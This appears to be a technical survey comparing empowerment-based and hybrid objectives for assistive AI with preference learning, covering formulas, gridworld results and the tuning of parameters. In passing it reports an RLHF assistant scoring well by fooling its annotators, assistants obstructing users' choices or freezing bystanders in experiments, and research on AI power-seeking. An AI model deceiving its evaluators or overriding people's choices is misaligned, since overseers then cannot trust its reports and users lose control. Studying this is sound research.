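# Hybrid empowerment designs compared with direct preference learning

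## Empowerment, preference learning and the designs that combine them

An assistive AI system works with a person or on their behalf, for example by completing code, helping to steer a vehicle or clearing obstacles from their path. Its designers must choose what it should maximize. The most common choice is preference learning, in which the system uses the person's choices, ratings or behavior to estimate what they want, then acts on that estimate. A smaller body of research starts from human empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions can change what happens next. An assistant built on that measure tries to widen what the person can do, without first working out what they want. Hybrid designs combine empowerment with learned goals or with other limits on the assistant. Researchers disagree about whether the combination offers anything that a good preference learner lacks, and much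 of the disagreement depends on how one defines the components.

### Empowerment

The measure comes from research on simple model organisms. Its originators, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, described it as "essentially quantifying the options available and visible to the organism". They treated the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by acting, and the message arrives as a later state of the world. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the most information it can carry. For a person in state $s$ who takes a sequence of actions $A$ and ends up in state $S_T$ after $T$ steps,

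$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(A\mid s)} I(A;S_T\mid s),\qquad I(A;S_T\mid s)=H(S_T\mid s)-H(S_T\mid A,s).$$

$H$ is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing the actions.

Suppose a person is in a corridor with $k$ doors, each of which leads to a different room and opens whenever the person pushes it. An observer who knows which door the person chose also knows where they will end up, so the second entropy is zero. The first entropy is largest when all rooms are equally likely, when it equals $\log_2 k$. Empowerment is therefore 0 bits with one room, 1 bit with two and 3 bits with eight. A ninth room adds only 0.17 bits, and a second door into the same room adds nothing. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proves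 the general rule, which earlier authors had stated: when actions have deterministic effects, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in the given number of steps.

Unreliable actions lower the capacity. If there are two rooms and the person lands in the wrong one a tenth of the time, the capacity falls from 1 bit to about 0.53. If they land in the wrong one half the time, it falls to zero, even though both rooms are still reachable.

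All of this concerns what the person could do. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in their introduction *Empowerment*, point out that the action distribution that attains the maximum is not the one the agent follows. It serves only to measure the situation. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use effective empowerment instead, the same kind of influence computed under the way the person actually behaves:

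$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,I(a^H_t;s^{+}\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the human and the assistant, their rules for choosing actions. The person's action at time $t$ is $a^H_t$, the state at a randomly drawn later time is $s^{+}$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later terms less weight. The formula contains no maximum. One practical reason is that an assistant can sample what a person does but not what a more capable person would do in the same place. Myers and colleagues also expect effective empowerment to direct help toward the states a person wants to reach, whereas the older measure counts every state alike.

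Empowerment and effective empowerment can differ widely. In the corridor with eight rooms, a person who always walks to the kitchen has 3 bits of empowerment but 0 bits of effective empowerment. A person who splits their visits evenly between the kitchen and the study has 1 bit of effective empowerment. More varied behavior raises the score, whether the variety comes from changing goals or from dithering. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves, for a closely related quantity, that if a person pursues each goal in a fixed way, every bit of influence they generate is also a bit of information about which goal they hold. So a measure that includes actual behavior already includes some evidence about what people want, even without an explicit list of goals.

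Terminology varies between papers. Ji and colleagues call the maximum "potential empowerment", while *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses plain "empowerment" for the effective version.

### Preference learning and the assistance game

Preference learning for language models usually begins with annotators comparing two outputs and picking the better one. Developers then train a reward model to give each output a score $r$, commonly assuming that a person picks $x$ over $y$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r(x)-r(y))})$. Finally, they train the assistant to produce outputs with high scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trace it to Christiano and colleagues, who in 2017 trained a reward model on a stream of human preferences while training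 a policy against it.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fits the assistant's policy directly to the comparisons, without a reward model. It is one of many preference learning methods. The alternative to a hybrid design may be DPO, a reward model, or any other method that estimates what a person wants and acts on the estimate.

One such method, common in robotics, is goal inference. The assistant starts with a list of candidate goals, a probability for each, and a model of how a person with each goal would act. After every action, it multiplies each goal's probability by the chance of that action under that goal, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a person is equally likely to be heading for the kitchen on the left or the study on the right, and they step left. If the model gives that step a 90 percent chance for someone going to the kitchen and a 20 percent chance for someone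 going to the study, the probability of the kitchen rises from 50 to about 82 percent.

The arithmetic can give wrong answers if the model is misspecified. If the person wants the bathroom, which is not on the list, no number of observations will raise its probability above zero. The assistant may also grow confident in the wrong room if people step left for reasons the model omits.

The general framework is the assistance game, which *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines as a game in which a human and an assistant act in a shared environment and receive the same reward at every step. The reward depends on parameters that only the human knows at the start, such as the tests that a finished program should pass in a coding task. The human chooses actions based on the state and the parameters, while the assistant must rely on the state and the history of what both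 have done. A good assistant therefore has reason to watch, ask questions, and hold off on actions that would be harmful if its current guess about the parameters were wrong.

Laidlaw and colleagues see assistance games as an improvement on RLHF. An RLHF assistant can earn a high score by fooling its annotators, and training on single, highly rated answers discourages it from hedging or asking for clarification. In an assistance game, the assistant's success depends on the true reward, regardless of the feedback. But assistance games are harder to solve, because the assistant must plan under uncertainty about the reward and needs a realistic model of how people respond to it.

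Researchers disagree about how empowerment relates to preference learning. Ellis and colleagues treat learning from comparisons as a special case of the assistance game in which the human acts only to inform the assistant about the reward. They put empowerment methods in the same framework, with empowerment as a proxy for the human's unknown reward. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, separate empowerment from assistance games, which they say require that a true utility function exists and that the assistant can identify it. The assistant they propose forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals, and their working hypothesis is that such an assistant can be both useful and safe.

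### Help without knowing the goal

The original appeal of empowerment was that it could avoid the weaknesses of goal inference. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin et al., 2020) illustrates this with a robot that operates four doors for a person who wants to go through door C. A robot that infers goals guesses B and opens the wrong door. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment opens both B and C because each leads somewhere new, so the person reaches their goal without the robot learning what it was. The robot gains nothing by opening A, which is too small for the person, or D, which leads to the same place as C.

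Du and colleagues also wanted the person to remain the main actor. When heavy objects block a hallway, a robot can carry the person through or clear a path. An assistant that maximizes the person's influence has a reason to clear the path. Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models by training a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer faces a real decision.

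An assistant that purely maximizes a person's empowerment has to observe the person's actions, or at least know which actions are open to them, and predict where those actions lead. It doesn't need a list of goals or a theory of how people pursue them. But the pure objective fails because it treats every distinguishable outcome as equally worth having.

Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child, which leaves the parents with far fewer choices of where to travel on vacation. An assistant that maximized their empowerment, measured by the places they could go, would score the childless future higher and so have a reason to obstruct their decision. Yet the parents make no mistake in giving up some options for something they want, as people do whenever they commit to a career or a place to live. A richer description of the state might also count the possibilities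 that parenthood opens, but the score would then depend on which possibilities the designer chose to include, and the assistant would no longer be neutral about what matters.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a starker case, in which a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. Under one policy, the assistant blocks all four goals and lets the person flip seven switches that don't affect any goal. The person can flip one switch or do nothing at each step, which gives 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. Under the other policy, the assistant freezes the switches and lets the person reach any one of the goals. The person can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or none at all, which gives 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. The first policy scores more than 5 bits higher, and the margin grows without limit as switches or steps are added. The environment is artificial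 and built to make the gap as wide as possible, but the gap has an ordinary cause. People care about a few coarse features of the world, such as whether a room is clean, while the world contains vastly more detail that they could influence to no purpose.

Empowerment also does not distinguish harmful options from useful ones, so a door onto a cliff edge counts as much as a door into a kitchen. An assistant that increases one person's options may reduce those of someone else whom the objective leaves out.

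### Hybrid designs and the question about them

A hybrid design is an objective that combines a human-empowerment term with at least one of four corrections. Goal mixing adds what the assistant has learned about the person's goals. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that the assistant favor keeping options open more strongly when it is less confident in those estimates. Variable restriction counts only influence over selected parts of the world, as in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), where a "sensor" picks out the components that matter. A harm filter rules out or penalizes actions that injure people or strip them of control. Yang and colleagues provide one possible measure for this filter, the drop in a person's effective empowerment. A rule of deference lets the person's instruction, correction or refusal determine what the assistant does,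 even if the empowerment term favors a different action.

The category has no sharp boundary. Du and colleagues already added empowerment to another reward, with a coefficient to balance the two, but that reward covered general requirements such as avoiding collisions and contained nothing about the person's goal. Their method is therefore not a hybrid in this sense, though they suggested hybrids as future work. Heitzig and Potham replace the empowerment measure. They score a person's power by how well that person could attain each goal in a wide family of possible goals, so $k$ goals that the person can certainly attain give $\log_2 k$ bits. In the switchboard example, this gives the helpful assistant the higher score because no switch serves any goal. However, whoever chooses the family of goals decides which outcomes count, much like a designer who restricts the variables. Heitzig and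 Potham also expect an assistant with their objective to accept correction without a separate rule.

Each correction to the pure empowerment objective brings back judgments that the objective was supposed to make unnecessary, such as a model of goals, a choice of variables, a definition of harm, or a ranking of whose instructions take priority. Most also add an empowerment weight or a threshold that someone has to tune. These additions are acceptable if the hybrid beats the strongest preference learner that has the same information, on a stated measure of success.

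A comparison of these designs has to start by choosing a measure of success, because an assistant can do well on one measure and badly on another. A person may reach their goal more often but more slowly, as Du and colleagues report for pure empowerment. An assistant may also help on average but do badly in the worst case, or finish today's task but leave the person less able to manage tomorrow's.

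The choice of preference-learning baseline matters just as much. An assistant that acts on its single best guess about the goal is easy to beat when that guess is wrong. One that keeps probabilities over many goals is harder to beat. One that solves the assistance game also plans for what it may learn later, so it may keep options open while it is unsure, even without an empowerment term. Beating the first kind of assistant is therefore weak evidence that a hybrid would beat the third.

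The easiest mistake in comparing a hybrid design with direct preference learning is to give one more information than the other. Suppose a designer restricts the empowerment term to the doors of a house and leaves out the light switches. That restriction uses knowledge about what people care about, and the designer could give the same knowledge to a goal-inference assistant as a list of candidate goals, one for each room. If the hybrid beats an assistant that lacks the list, the reason may be this knowledge rather than the empowerment term.

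## What each correction adds to the objective

A fair comparison between a hybrid design and a preference learner must account for the information the hybrid's designer had to supply. This depends on which corrections the design uses, because each fixes a different failure of pure empowerment and requires different information.

### Goal mixing

The simplest correction adds empowerment to a reward that already reflects what the person wants:

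$$R(s)=\hat R(s)+\lambda\,\mathcal{E}(s).$$

$\hat R$ is the estimated reward, $\mathcal{E}$ is the person's empowerment and $\lambda$ is the empowerment weight. The form comes from Du and colleagues. In their version, the first term covered only general requirements. Using a learned reward as the first term gives the assistant a reason to prefer some outcomes over others. If the parents in the vacation example clearly want a child, $\hat R$ can outweigh the trips they give up.

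The designer now needs everything that a preference learner needs to produce $\hat R$, plus a time horizon for empowerment, a way to estimate empowerment, and the weight $\lambda$, which sets how much estimated reward one bit of empowerment is worth. Suppose the assistant can take a person straight to the room it thinks they want, but doing so reduces the number of rooms they can reach from eight to two. Empowerment falls by 2 bits, so the assistant does it only if the estimated reward rises by more than $2\lambda$.

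Neither term determines how many units of reward a bit is worth, and the scale of a learned reward can shift. Under the usual model of comparisons, if 73 percent of annotators prefer one output to another, the rewards differ by 1. If 95 percent prefer it, they differ by about 2.9. A more consistent group of annotators therefore produces larger reward differences, and the same $\lambda$ has less effect. The weight can be tuned by trial in a simulator, as Du and colleagues did for their lunar lander by searching values from 0.00001 to 10. But tuning requires a measure of success, which is hard to define when nobody knows the person's goal.

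*Constructive Alignment* proposes that options should matter more when preference estimates are less certain. This could be written as a weight $\lambda(c)$ on options that decreases with confidence $c$. The paper states the principle only in words, without a function or a measure of confidence, although it writes its four other requirements as formal constraints.

The choice of function affects how much the weight falls. In the earlier example, a single step to the left raised the probability that a person wanted the kitchen from 50 to 82 percent. That step reduces the weight by almost two thirds if the weight is proportional to the chance that the best guess is wrong, but by about one third if it is proportional to the entropy of the two probabilities. Both rules fit the principle, but they also depend on the goal model's own confidence. If the model omits the true goal, it may become confident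 in a wrong one, which would reduce the weight when the person most needs it.

*Constructive Alignment* proposes that the assistant preserve a person's ability to revise their beliefs and values, as well as their options in the outside world. This requires a model of how the assistant's behavior changes what people believe and want.

### Variable restriction

A designer who doesn't want to learn goals can instead decide which parts of the world count. Let $\phi$ be a function that keeps the chosen features of a state and discards the rest. The objective becomes

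$$\mathcal{E}_\phi(s)=\max_{p(A\mid s)} I(A;\phi(S_T)\mid s).$$

This correction fixes the switchboard failure. If $\phi$ records only which of the four goals the person reached, or that they reached none, then blocking the goals and freeing the switches scores 0 bits instead of 9. Opening the goals scores 2.3 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the five possible outcomes.

The restricted score can never exceed the original, because part of a state cannot carry more information about a person's actions than the whole state. Anything that $\phi$ discards has no value to the assistant. For example, if the score counts only the rooms a person can reach, the assistant has no reason to keep their telephone working.

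Experimenters already make such choices, partly to keep the computation manageable. Du and colleagues counted the distinct final positions of the person and the surrounding blocks in their gridworld. For the lunar lander, they replaced empowerment with the variance of the craft's final position over ten random simulations, so speed and tilt mattered only through their effect on position.

The designer must also decide how finely to measure each feature. Suppose a person controls the position of a chair and, independently, whether to accept a medical treatment. If $\phi$ distinguishes 100 chair positions, the chair contributes up to 6.6 bits and the treatment up to 1. If it distinguishes only two, they contribute equally. The resolution therefore determines how much each choice counts in the objective, even without an explicit weight. Separate weights for each feature would make these priorities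 visible, but someone would have to set them all.

### Harm filters

Restricting the variables to rooms and other locations does not deal with the cliff, since the bottom of a cliff is also a location. A harm filter excludes policies that cause more than an allowed amount of harm:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\pi)\le\varepsilon.$$

$J$ is the rest of the objective, $D$ measures harm, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on harm. A softer version replaces the limit with a penalty of weight $\mu$, subtracting $\mu D(\pi)$ from the objective.

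Most of the difficulty is in defining $D$. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* measures harm to a bystander as the loss of effective empowerment relative to a reference policy:

$$D_B(\pi_A,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=J_B(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-J_B(\pi_A).$$

$J_B$ adds up the bystander's effective empowerment over time, discounting later steps. It doesn't need a list of injuries. It can also detect a loss that a check on reachable places would miss, as when a person still gets around but only because somebody else moves them. However, it doesn't capture pain that leaves a person's influence intact.

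The result depends on the reference policy, which in the experiments is an assistant that acts at random rather than no assistant. In some environments the assistant can freeze the bystander, and a random assistant will sometimes do so. A trained assistant that froze the bystander equally often would therefore show little or no measured harm from doing so.

*Constructive Alignment* applies a similar filter to changes in a person's preferences. It compares the preferences expected under the assistant's policy with those expected under a baseline policy, and limits both the difference at any one time and the total over the interaction. The baseline might be minimal intervention in one setting and a human tutor in another. A baseline of no intervention can preserve harm that is already under way, such as an addiction, so the paper describes it as inadequate for those cases. The designer has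 to choose a distance between preference states, a baseline and two limits before the filter can exclude anything.

### Deference

If harm means lost empowerment, a filter will not stop an assistant from obstructing the parents who want a child, since the obstruction preserves their options. A rule of deference lets them settle the matter:

$$a_R=\begin{cases}u & \text{if } V(u,s)=1,\\ a^{*} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

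Here $a_R$ is what the assistant does, $u$ is what the person has told it to do, and $a^{*}$ is the best action under the rest of the objective. The function $V$ indicates whether the person has given a valid instruction.

The formula is short because all the hard decisions are in the definition of $V$. A spoken "stop" is easy to classify, but a person may also push a robot's arm away, ignore a suggestion or say something sarcastic. The designer must decide which of these count as instructions, who may give instructions about what, how long an instruction lasts, whose instruction prevails when two people disagree, and whether an instruction can override the harm filter.

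Strict deference needs no empowerment weight, but it usually needs a confidence threshold. If a speech recognizer reports a 60 percent chance that someone said "stop", the assistant has to stop or continue. A low threshold causes needless interruptions, and a high one misses real refusals.

Instructions also need interpretation. "Clear a path" doesn't specify which path, so the assistant must infer it from the context and from where the person seems to be going. Even if the designer left goals out of the objective, the assistant may therefore need to infer them to carry out instructions.

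### Weights across people

An assistant that affects several people needs a way to trade one person's influence against another's. The simplest is a weighted sum:

$$J(\pi_A)=J_U(\pi_A)+\lambda_B J_B(\pi_A).$$

$J_U$ and $J_B$ are the effective empowerment of the user and a bystander over time. If $\lambda_B$ is zero, the assistant has no reason to avoid harming the bystander.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* tests how often that harm occurs. In its gridworlds, a user and a bystander walk toward their own goals while an assistant moves boxes around them. The experimenters trained each assistant to serve only the user, then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under a random assistant. They generated 400 layouts on a 5×5 grid, 100 for each set of abilities. The share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment was as follows.

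| What the assistant can do | Assistant maximizes the user's empowerment | Assistant pursues the user's goal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly only in the last two rows. The experimenters suggest that the goal-pursuing assistant froze the bystander to stop it from interfering with the user. They describe this assistant as inferring the goal, but its observations include the goal, according to an appendix. The comparison may therefore reveal more about pursuing a single goal than about mistaken inference.

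The rates also depend on how the experimenters built and scored the layouts. Their generator starts the user in a place where boxes can trap them, which makes conflict over space more likely. To estimate empowerment, they simulate three steps for each possible first move and record only the square where the person ends up. Everyone else, including the assistant, moves at random, so the trained policy affects the estimate only through the situations it creates, not through what the assistant would do next.

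A preliminary experiment gave the bystander's empowerment the same weight as the user's. It used 110 generated layouts in which an agent had to collect a key before it could enter its goal. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In those layouts, the equal-weight objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and had no significant effect in the rest. It also significantly increased the bystander's reward and reduced the user's.

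The figure of 106 out of 110 is not typical, since the same kind of assistant did this in 27 to 56 percent of the other layouts. The experiment shows that including the bystander can help, but that equal weights do not guarantee an improvement and can leave the user worse off.

Equal weights may also fail to treat people equally. Someone with many available actions can contribute more bits than someone with few, so the assistant may gain more by helping the person with more actions. An assistant maximizing a plain sum would take one person's last bit to give 1.1 bits to someone who already had five. To calculate the sum, the assistant also has to know what actions each bystander can take, which is often unrealistic outside a gridworld.

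### The power metric of Heitzig and Potham

Heitzig and Potham replace the plain sum with a formula derived partly from axioms, conditions they think any reasonable measure should meet. Their metric starts with one person's chance of attaining one goal and builds up to the long-term power of everyone the assistant affects.

A goal $g$ is a set of states in which the person would have what they want. The person's capability to attain it is

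$$C_h^{g}(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ satisfies } g,\\ 0 & \text{if the process has ended without } g,\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}[C_h^{g}(s')] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor below 1, so $C$ is the probability of attaining the goal, reduced for delay. With $\gamma_h=0.99$, a goal that the person is certain to reach in ten steps has a capability of about 0.90. The expectation depends on the model's predictions of how the person, the assistant and everyone else will act.

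The next step adds up capabilities over all possible goals:

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_g C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}.$$

A larger exponent $\zeta$ favors goals that the person can attain reliably. Two goals that they can attain with certainty give 1 bit for any $\zeta$. Four goals, each attainable half the time, also give 1 bit when $\zeta=1$, but 0 bits when $\zeta=2$. Individual power can be negative. For example, if chance alone selects one of $k$ equally likely goals, $\zeta=2$ gives $-\log_2 k$ bits.

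The metric then combines individuals:

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}.$$

$\xi$ controls aversion to inequality. With two people and $\xi=1$, $P$ is 1 if each has 2 bits, but about $-0.09$ if one has 4 bits and the other has none. A plain sum would be 4 bits in both cases.

The same parameter, $\xi$, determines how strongly the objective protects a person's last choice. Heitzig and Potham prove that if $k\le 2^\xi-1$, no gain to $k$ other people who start with 1 bit each can compensate for reducing one person from 1 bit to 0. At $\xi=1$, this protects a person against the gains of one other, but two others could outweigh the loss if each rose above 2 bits. Protecting one person against the gains of a million others would require a $\xi$ of about 20.

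The last aggregation covers time and uncertainty. It adds up a term $Z_t$ that grows when power is low, now or at any later step, and then averages over possible futures:

$$Z_t=\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma_r^{k}\,2^{-\eta P(s_{t+k})},\qquad L(s_t)=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\big[Z_t^{\,\rho}\big].$$

The assistant's discount factor $\gamma_r$ gives later power less weight. A positive $\eta$ penalizes periods of low power even if later periods make up for them, and a positive $\rho$ penalizes uncertainty about the future. The assistant chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $2^{\beta_r Q_r}$, where $Q_r$ is the long-term power expected after each action. A larger $\beta_r$ makes the action with the highest $Q_r$ more likely. Heitzig and Potham keep $\beta_r$ finite because fully maximizing an imperfect metric could be dangerous.

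These formulas contain seven parameters. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) used an earlier form of the metric in a small gridworld. The table lists the parameter values from that paper beside what the later axioms determine.

| Parameter | What it controls | What the axioms determine | 2025 value |
|---|---|---|---:|
| $\gamma_h$ | Cost of delay in attaining a goal | Delay must have a cost, but its size and form are free | 0.99 |
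| $\zeta$ | Preference for reliable goals | Greater than 1 | 2 |
| $\xi$ | Protection of people with little power | Greater than 0 | 1 |
| $\gamma_r$ | Importance of later power | Between 0 and 1 | 0.99 |
| $\eta$ | Aversion to uneven power over time | Neither sign nor size | 1.1 |
| $\rho$ | Aversion to uncertainty | Neither sign nor size | 1, implied by the formula |
| $\beta_r$ | How strictly the assistant maximizes | Nothing | 5 |

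The axioms lead to the logarithm and the exponent $\zeta$ in the formula for individual power, and to the exponential that protects people who have little. They allow several forms for capability, and Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest, which they call "a pragmatic choice". For time and uncertainty, the axioms permit indifference to variation and even a preference for it. Heitzig and Potham choose aversion to it because they want the assistant to reduce both inequality over time and risk.

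Where the axioms narrow a parameter, they do so through a value judgment. Under one axiom, for example, moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one improves the total. A designer who rejects this axiom has no reason to accept the resulting formula. The preferred value $\zeta=2$ rests on a weaker argument from symmetry, because this value places complete powerlessness in a random world as far below zero as complete control is above it.

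The axioms also don't specify which people to include in the sum. Adding a person with finite power always lowers $P$, however well off that person is. This isn't a problem in Heitzig and Potham's model, which assumes a fixed population. If the population could change, the metric would count the birth of a child as a loss, apart from any effect on other people, and the family example would fail for another reason. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that large applications will raise questions of population ethics and of who counts as human.

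#### The goals and the model of people

The metric also needs a set of possible goals and a prediction of how a person would pursue each one. Heitzig and Potham hope that language models could supply the goals from general data about what people want, without records of any particular person. But the formula counts every goal equally, so the result depends on how the designer divides up the goals. If "paint the door" appears as eight goals, one for each color, while "leave the building" appears once, an assistant could gain more by providing paint than by unlocking the exit.

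They consider removing this choice by making every state its own goal. That would bring back the switchboard problem, because each arrangement of useless switches would become something a person might want.

The model of people needs further inputs. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham specify how often a person acts from habit, what those habits are, how reliably the person chooses good actions otherwise, and what they expect others to do. Reliability alone can change the assistant's behavior considerably. If the assistant can decide how many options to offer, each leading to a different goal, the metric favors about

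$$k\approx\frac{e^{\beta_h}-1}{\zeta-1},$$

where $\beta_h$ measures how reliably the person chooses. With $\zeta=2$, the best menu has about six options at $\beta_h=2$ and nineteen at $\beta_h=3$. Lowering $\zeta$ to 1.5 doubles both numbers. So an error in the human model can overwhelm someone with choices or withhold choices they could have used, even though the assistant never guesses their goal.

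The 2025 version of this model makes the deliberately unrealistic assumption that people expect the worst action the robot has not ruled out. Suppose a robot secretly plans to bring water if a person presses one unlabeled button and tea if they press another. The modeled person cannot tell which button is better and presses at random, so they attain each goal half the time. With $\zeta=2$ and no discounting, their power is $-1$ bit. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to the labels, a fully rational person has $+1$ bit. Heitzig and Potham say they include the pessimistic assumption because it gives the robot a reason to make such commitments. Since a designer can use the human model to produce desired robot behavior, it is harder to judge the model only by how well it predicts people.

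#### Power as a limit on assistance

Heitzig and Potham also suggest using the metric as a filter on an assistant that learns and pursues its user's goals. With $\rho=1$, an action $a_r$ is permissible if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-2^{-L(s')}\mid s,a_r\big]\ge-\frac{2^{-\eta P(s)}}{1-\gamma_r}.$$

The baseline on the right-hand side is the value of keeping aggregate power at its present level indefinitely. The assistant may pursue the learned goal as long as it expects the value of aggregate power to be at least that high. The constraint removes $\lambda$, the exchange rate between reward and empowerment, but keeps the parameters inside $L$ and $P$. One person may still lose power if others gain enough, and there may be situations where no available action meets the constraint.

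The metric does not by itself ensure that people could cope if the assistant stopped working. To discourage dependence, Heitzig and Potham propose that the assistant assume at every step a small chance that it will fail. They also describe a version in which it plans for the possibility that it becomes corrupted and works against people. A designer would have to choose the assumed rates of failure and corruption.

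### Whether these inputs are easier to supply

A preference learner also depends on difficult assumptions. It needs a source of feedback, a model of how that feedback relates to what people want, and a prior (the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence). If it serves several people, it must also decide how to weigh them, as a hybrid must.

Variable restriction on its own can require fewer inputs than preference learning. It needs a model of what actions do, a choice of features and a horizon, but no feedback or theory of human choice. Goal mixing requires more than preference learning because it adds the empowerment term to a complete preference learner. Harm filters and deference fall between these cases, and their position depends on how much inference they need to recognize harm or interpret an instruction.

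Heitzig and Potham's metric is neutral about goals and doesn't need feedback from the person or a prior over their actual goals. But it still needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people act on each, which are the main inputs to goal inference. An assistant with these inputs could start estimating the person's goal from their behavior, and Heitzig and Potham note that such beliefs could replace the equal weights in their sum.

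Whether the inputs are easier to get right depends partly on how developers can find errors in them. Developers can test a reward model against comparisons held out of its training, and evidence can outweigh a wrong prior if the true goal is on the list. They can also test the parts of a hybrid that make predictions, such as its model of what actions do. But no prediction fails when $\lambda$ is too high, when $\phi$ omits something people care about, or when $\xi$ is 1 and should have been 5.

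Explicit parameters are easier for the public to scrutinize. People can argue about whether one person's last remaining choice should outweigh the gains of a thousand others, whereas in a reward model, annotators' judgments may decide the same question without anyone noticing. A designer could also set $\xi$ by surveying the people affected, which would be preference learning applied to the distribution of power instead of to the task.

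## The case that a hybrid is reward learning with a value on options

Critics can argue that a hybrid is redundant, even if its inputs are easy to supply, because a good preference learner already protects people's options. An assistant that maximizes a person's expected success while unsure of their goal has a reason to keep their options open. Empowerment approximates the same expected success for an assistant that treats every goal as equally likely and never updates. A hybrid replaces those equal probabilities with what it learns about the person's goals, so on this view it amounts to reward learning with an extra reward for options.

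### Uncertainty already gives options a value

Economists explained in the 1970s why an uncertain decision maker should accept some loss to keep a choice open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land when development is irreversible and better information about its benefits will arrive later. Comparing only the costs and benefits expected today makes development look too attractive because it leaves out the option to wait for that information. This holds even for a decision maker who doesn't mind risk.

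The same reasoning applies to the assistant that watches a person set off for the kitchen or the study. If both are equally likely and the assistant carries the person to one of them at once, it succeeds half the time. Suppose instead that it watches one step first, with the probabilities used earlier. The person steps left 55 percent of the time, and the kitchen is then the right choice with probability 0.82. Otherwise they step right, and the study is the right choice with probability 0.89. The assistant then succeeds 85 percent of the time, so waiting is worth 35 percentage points minus the penalty for the delay, even though the assistant's objective has no term for options.

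Options can have value even if the assistant learns nothing more about the person's goal, because the person already knows it. For example, clearing a path helps someone even if the assistant never discovers where they are going.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, proved something close to the converse. He considered a person who chooses a menu now and will pick one item from it later. Suppose this person never prefers a menu to a larger one that contains it. Suppose also that if adding some items to a menu brings no benefit, adding them still brings none after the menu has grown in other ways. With finitely many items, their choices between menus then match those of someone who is unsure of their own future tastes and maximizes

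$$V(M)=\sum_{\omega}\max_{x\in M}u(x,\omega).$$

Here $M$ is a menu, $\omega$ is a possible future taste, and $u(x,\omega)$ is the worth of item $x$ to someone with that taste, already multiplied by the taste's probability.

Counting options is a special case of this formula. Suppose there is one possible taste for each item, which assigns 1 to that item and 0 to all others. $V(M)$ is then the number of items on the menu, so an assistant that prefers whichever situation offers more outcomes chooses as if it were unsure what the person will want. The theorem doesn't establish why someone prefers more options, since they may simply like having a choice, but the critics' argument requires only that the behavior match.

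This part of the argument assumes a preference learner that accounts for its uncertainty about the goal when it plans. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), illustrate why that matters with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A genie aware of its uncertainty about the king's wishes could have asked whether he meant food as well. Van Roy adds that learning about rewards while acting still needs algorithms that work at scale. The claim that preference learning already values options therefore applies to a well-designed preference learner, and many deployed systems fall short of that.

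An assistant that maximizes expected success has no reason to preserve other options once it is certain of the goal, just as certainty removes its reason to let a person switch it off.

### Empowerment as success averaged over possible goals

In the corridor example, if the building has eight rooms and the person is equally likely to want any of them, their chance of being able to reach the room they want is $k/8$ when $k$ doors open. Their empowerment is $\log_2 k$, which equals 3 plus the base-2 logarithm of that chance, so the two measures always rank corridors in the same order.

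Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, define power directly as an average over reward functions:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V_R^{*}(s)-R(s)\big].$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over reward functions, and $V_R^{*}(s)$ is the highest expected discounted reward an agent with reward function $R$ could get from state $s$. The formula subtracts the reward of the present state, which the agent receives whatever it does, and rescales the rest to an average per step. Turner and colleagues wanted to know when AI systems would seek power for themselves, but the same formula can describe a person's situation. If the person stays in the room they choose, and each room's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, their power with $k$ open doors is $k/(k+1)$.

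| Open doors | Empowerment in bits | Chance of reaching the wanted room out of eight | Average reward of the best open room |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

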